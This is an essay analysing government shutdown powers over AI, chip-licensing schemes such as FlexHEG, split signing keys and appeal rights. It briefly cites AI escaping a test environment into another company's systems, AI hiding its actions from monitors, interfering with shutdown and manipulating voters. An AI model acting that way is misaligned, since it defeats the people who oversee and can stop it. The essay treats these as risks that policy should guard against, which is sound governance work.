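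A chip licence would have worked more slowly than the letter. Suppose customers had run the models on their own chips under thirty-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly over the month, and the department had stopped renewing the licences on 12 June. By 30 June, 18 days later, 60 per cent of the chips would have stopped, and the rest would have run without interruption. But refusing to renew would also have affected copies on customers' own machines, which a developer can't switch off.

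In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warned that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would settle part of this for the largest AI developers. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after deciding that a listed incident had occurred. The list includes interference with a lawful shutdown, AI that hides its actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

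The bill's appeal process favours the government. A developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A grid company that relied on the developer's model would get a warning where practicable, but would have no right to appeal under the bill, even though its customers could lose power.

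The best reply to the fear of government abuse is that officials may sometimes need to stop an AI system quickly and currently have no dependable way to do it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, and backup generators might keep the data centre running even after the power was cut. Refusing a chip licence could also be much narrower than the June order, since the authority could refuse one control room's chips and renew everyone else's.

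That reply is strongest for AI that has escaped its operator's control and weaker for AI used by hospitals and utilities, because their regulators can already order them to stop using a system and expect them to obey.

### What the authority would learn

Licensing would also give officials information about the people and companies using the chips. Licence applications in Petrie's scheme could state who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for, and Aguirre's remote governor would receive data on a cluster's activity. If a licence covers a set amount of use, even a bare renewal request reveals how heavily a chip is used, because a busy chip needs renewal sooner. An official with the renewal dates for thousands of chips could tell when a company had started a large training run, and could pass that on to a competitor. If a newspaper ran its own AI to search leaked documents, its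 renewal dates would reveal when it was unusually busy.

If licences expire on a calendar date, renewals don't reveal how heavily a chip is used, because every chip renews at the same interval. FlexHEG could also report only whether a cluster's total use had passed a limit. Neither method hides the register of owners and addresses, so the law would have to restrict who could read it and how long the authority could keep it. The EU's three-hour limit on keeping most remote tachograph readings is a useful model.

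### Who can afford to be licensed?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known market-based case against AI licensing in a June 2023 essay, a few weeks after OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for a licensing agency. They argued that licensing would not work, because falling costs would soon let too many people train capable models. They also argued that it would leave more power with the few companies that had licences, and that if most software came to depend on those companies' models, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere.

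*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) groups licensing with other attempts to keep AI in few hands, and argues instead for resilience, meaning defences that let society cope when AI fails or someone misuses it. Maldonado has since made a similar point about shutdown orders, which fully work only on models that a vendor hosts. If an open-weight model can do the same thing, restricting the hosted one pushes users towards a model that nobody can recall.

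Some large developers accept a licensing power in principle. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. He may be sincere, but a large company can also bear the fixed cost of an assessment far more easily than a start-up can.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument mainly concerns permission to build models, so it applies less to permission to run a power grid. Utilities rarely compete with start-ups, and a separate shutdown device is the kind of resilience they recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about concentration still applies to the utilities' suppliers, and a hardware rule would make it apply to chipmakers too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,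 warn that a manufacturer may build security functions so deeply into its products that governments would struggle to make rivals copy them. They suggest starting from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which any chipmaker could use.

Exemptions could protect small firms. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and it exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Those limits make sense for a law about the most powerful models but would be a mistake for electricity, because a small supplier's balancing model can cause as large a blackout as a big supplier's. For electricity, an exemption based on use works better. The regulator could require a licence for AI that sends commands to batteries but not for AI that only advises staff.

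Another reply is that hardware checks could make it safer to allow open models, which would help small firms and poor countries. Gomes argues that if chips kept records and enforced limits, governments could let model weights circulate freely. But his own evidence weakens the case, because retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes far too little computation to trigger a rule about large training runs. FlexHEG could offer more protection by encrypting a model so that it ran only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. But users could not then alter the model, and being able to alter it is much of the reason they want open weights.

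### Whose permission would an importer need?

Britain had no say in the decision to shut down Fable 5. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes the MP Alistair Carns, who said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Because hospitals were only piloting it, the shutdown probably did limited harm to patients. A shutdown a year later might have done much more, if doctors had come to rely on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Europe's only developer of the most advanced AI is France's Mistral, whose models lag behind American ones.

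In September, the British government rejected calls for its own AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A British switch wouldn't have helped in June, because the decision to cut off British users came from Washington.

Compulsory chip locks could spread this dependence from hosted models to the machines in a country's own buildings. China has already objected. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no evidence of a backdoor. China had its own reasons to steer buyers towards domestic chips, but even an unproven allegation could make customers nervous.

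Nvidia denied the allegation and, on 5 August, published a statement rejecting kill switches and backdoors in any chip, citing the failed Clipper chip as a warning. The company had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese buyers, but its argument still holds for foreign sales. A hospital in Jakarta or Nairobi has little reason to choose a chip whose licence an American official can refuse to renew if it can buy one without that condition.

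Many countries have little choice of supplier. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. He also cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who counted 49 cloud regions with AI processors in those two countries and 52 in the rest of the world. They call places with no such processors "compute deserts". Gomes argues that falling prices don't remove the dependence, because a country that rents cheap AI still sends its data through a foreign provider.

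Defenders of chip locks can reply that importers already depend on the exporter for new chips, repairs and signed firmware, and that a lock with published terms might be more predictable than a surprise letter. FlexHEG could also reduce that dependence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how a developer could place a model on another state's protected chips and give that state private access that the developer couldn't revoke. The developer would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. For this to work, the chips would also have to keep running after a missed update.

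A simpler solution is to let the importing country hold the signing key for its own chips. If the purpose is to keep Kenya's grid safe, Kenya's electricity regulator should decide which chips run it. American officials would dislike this if they wanted the lock to enforce export controls, because a foreign regulator could keep licensing smuggled chips. A country offered locked chips can therefore learn a lot about the lock's purpose by asking to hold the signing key.

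### When nobody refuses and the chips stop anyway

A licensing service can also fail by accident. Suppose 100 utilities each lose their AI for one day a year, for unrelated reasons. More than three would lose it on the same day only about once in 15 years. If they all depended instead on daily licences from one server that failed one day a year, each would still lose its AI for one day a year, but all 100 would lose it on the same day. That is much worse, because grids often rely on their neighbours for emergency power.

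With longer licences and staggered expiry dates, an outage at the authority would stop chips gradually rather than all at once. If thirty-day licences expire evenly through the month and the authority renews each one five days early, an outage of up to five days stops no chips. A ten-day outage stops those whose licences had between five and ten days left, or about 17 per cent (5 ÷ 30). Losing every copy of a signing key that nobody can replace would stop all the chips permanently within about five weeks.

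Chips could instead keep running when no renewal arrives, which engineers call failing open. In the usual design, called failing closed, the chip stops. The table compares the two designs for the grid company.

| What happens | Chip fails closed | Chip fails open |
|---|---|---|
| The licensing server breaks down | The AI stops when its allowance runs out | The AI keeps balancing the grid |
| The regulator finds a dangerous fault and refuses renewal | The AI stops when its allowance runs out | The AI stops only if a signed refusal reaches the chip |
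| The company disconnects the chip to avoid a refusal | The AI stops when its allowance runs out | The AI keeps running |

Failing open is nearly useless against a smuggler, but it is reasonable for the grid company, because its regulator can send an inspector to the control room if a refusal has no effect. Failing closed is also tolerable if the simple backup controller takes over the batteries. But the company would have to test that handover regularly, and the regulator would have to consider what would happen if a hundred utilities switched to their backups on the same afternoon.

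### Any three of five

The most direct protection against a rogue official is to split the signing key. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, based on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7. Someone chooses a parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

Five bodies each receive one point on it. The electricity regulator gets f(1) = 12, a court gets f(2) = 21, a standards agency gets f(3) = 34, the grid operators' association gets f(4) = 51 and a consumer body gets f(5) = 72. The first three can recover the key by calculating

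3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can't, because a parabola through their two points could have any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps one or two shares from revealing anything about the key. They can also combine the holders' partial signatures without assembling the whole key on one computer.

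Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each share in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of getting at least three is about

10 × 0.01³ ≈ 1 in 100,000,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. A single key would have a 1 in 100 chance of theft. Splitting it protects equally well against loss, because the authority can still sign if any two shares disappear.

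The number of signatures required also decides who can block a renewal, which is the abuse that worries a hospital or a critic.

| Signatures needed | Holders who can issue a licence together | Holders who can block a renewal together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three of the five signatures is a fair compromise for the grid. If all five were required, any one holder could shut down the grid's AI just by being unavailable. Requiring only two would make a wrongful refusal hard, but it would let two careless bodies license a dangerous system.

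A split key can't help if one minister appoints and can dismiss three of the holders. It also doesn't prevent a government from bypassing the chips. In June the Commerce Department needed only a letter to the developer, and it could send the same kind of letter to a company whose chips had valid licences.

### Rules, deadlines and judges

Public rules can limit what the key holders may consider. For example, the rules might require the authority to renew every grid licence unless the chip had failed a security check, the model no longer matched its certificate, or inspectors had found chips missing. An official who wanted to refuse a company for criticising the government would then have to invent one of those grounds.

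Fixed rules also miss dangers that nobody foresaw. Tom's Hardware reported that sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so an identical break-in apparently wouldn't trigger its emergency power. A regulator will want some discretion for such cases, and a short time limit on that discretion would leave less room for abuse.

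Licences that only expire, with no "off" signal, prevent a sudden shutdown and give the owner time to go to court, but a dangerous system keeps running for the same time. They also wrongly put the burden on the owner, because the authority can stop a system by not renewing its licence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes that the government should have to prove its case for restricting an AI model. It would need an independently validated finding and a written decision, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. A chip authority could apply the same principle by having its software renew every licence automatically unless the authority had published a finding against the operator.

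A court could then review the finding and overturn it. Until the court ruled, the authority could issue licences for a week at a time, so that a mistaken refusal didn't cause harm before the appeal was heard. If the AI looked too dangerous to leave in charge even for a week, the court could order the company to use its backup controller. However, appeals would protect only people who could get to the court, and a British hospital might struggle to challenge an American refusal in time.

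*Resourced Authority* would give some of the power to the people an AI affects, through the vote in which many small contributions count for more than a large one. Starting an AI takes a larger margin of support than keeping it running. In the earlier example, supporters scored 100 and an objector 36, a margin of 64. If the rules required 70 to start and 40 to continue, a running system would carry on but a new one would have to wait for more support. The gap between the two thresholds stops small changes in opinion from repeatedly switching the AI on and off. *Resourced Authority* identifies manipulation of the voters by the AI itself as the main unsolved problem. The risk is greater with a chatbot, which talks to its voters every day, than with a battery controller, which has little chance to influence them.

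### Two governments, two processors

None of these domestic remedies would satisfy a country that thinks the chip's designer has hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that rival blocs either design the FlexHEG components together, justifying each choice to one another, or build duplicates. With duplicates, all data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also make its own protective enclosure, one inside the other. They think a rise in overhead from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent would be bearable.

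The duplicate processor prevents either bloc from secretly loosening the rules or reading the other's data, because both processors must agree. It protects much less against a wrongful shutdown. A single disagreement locks the device, so a bloc that had hidden a way to make its own processor give wrong answers could lock it at any time. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc build the guarantee processor for another's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could restrict those chips unexpectedly.

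They also consider how governments could share control over changes to the rules, either by giving named approvers a veto or by requiring a supermajority. A veto protects a minority from new restrictions but can block a security fix that everyone else wants. As a fallback, they propose a baseline set of rules that would also serve as a bill of rights. If that baseline permanently allowed hospital and grid work, those systems would keep running during a dispute between governments. FlexHEG also keeps its tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no government can remotely trigger that response and wipe another country's chips.

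Countries outside both blocs could trust the paired processors as long as they trusted the two blocs not to collude. They would still have no vote on the rules unless the blocs gave them one. A country with only a few imported chips may benefit more from a permanent exemption for its hospitals than from one seat in a large assembly.
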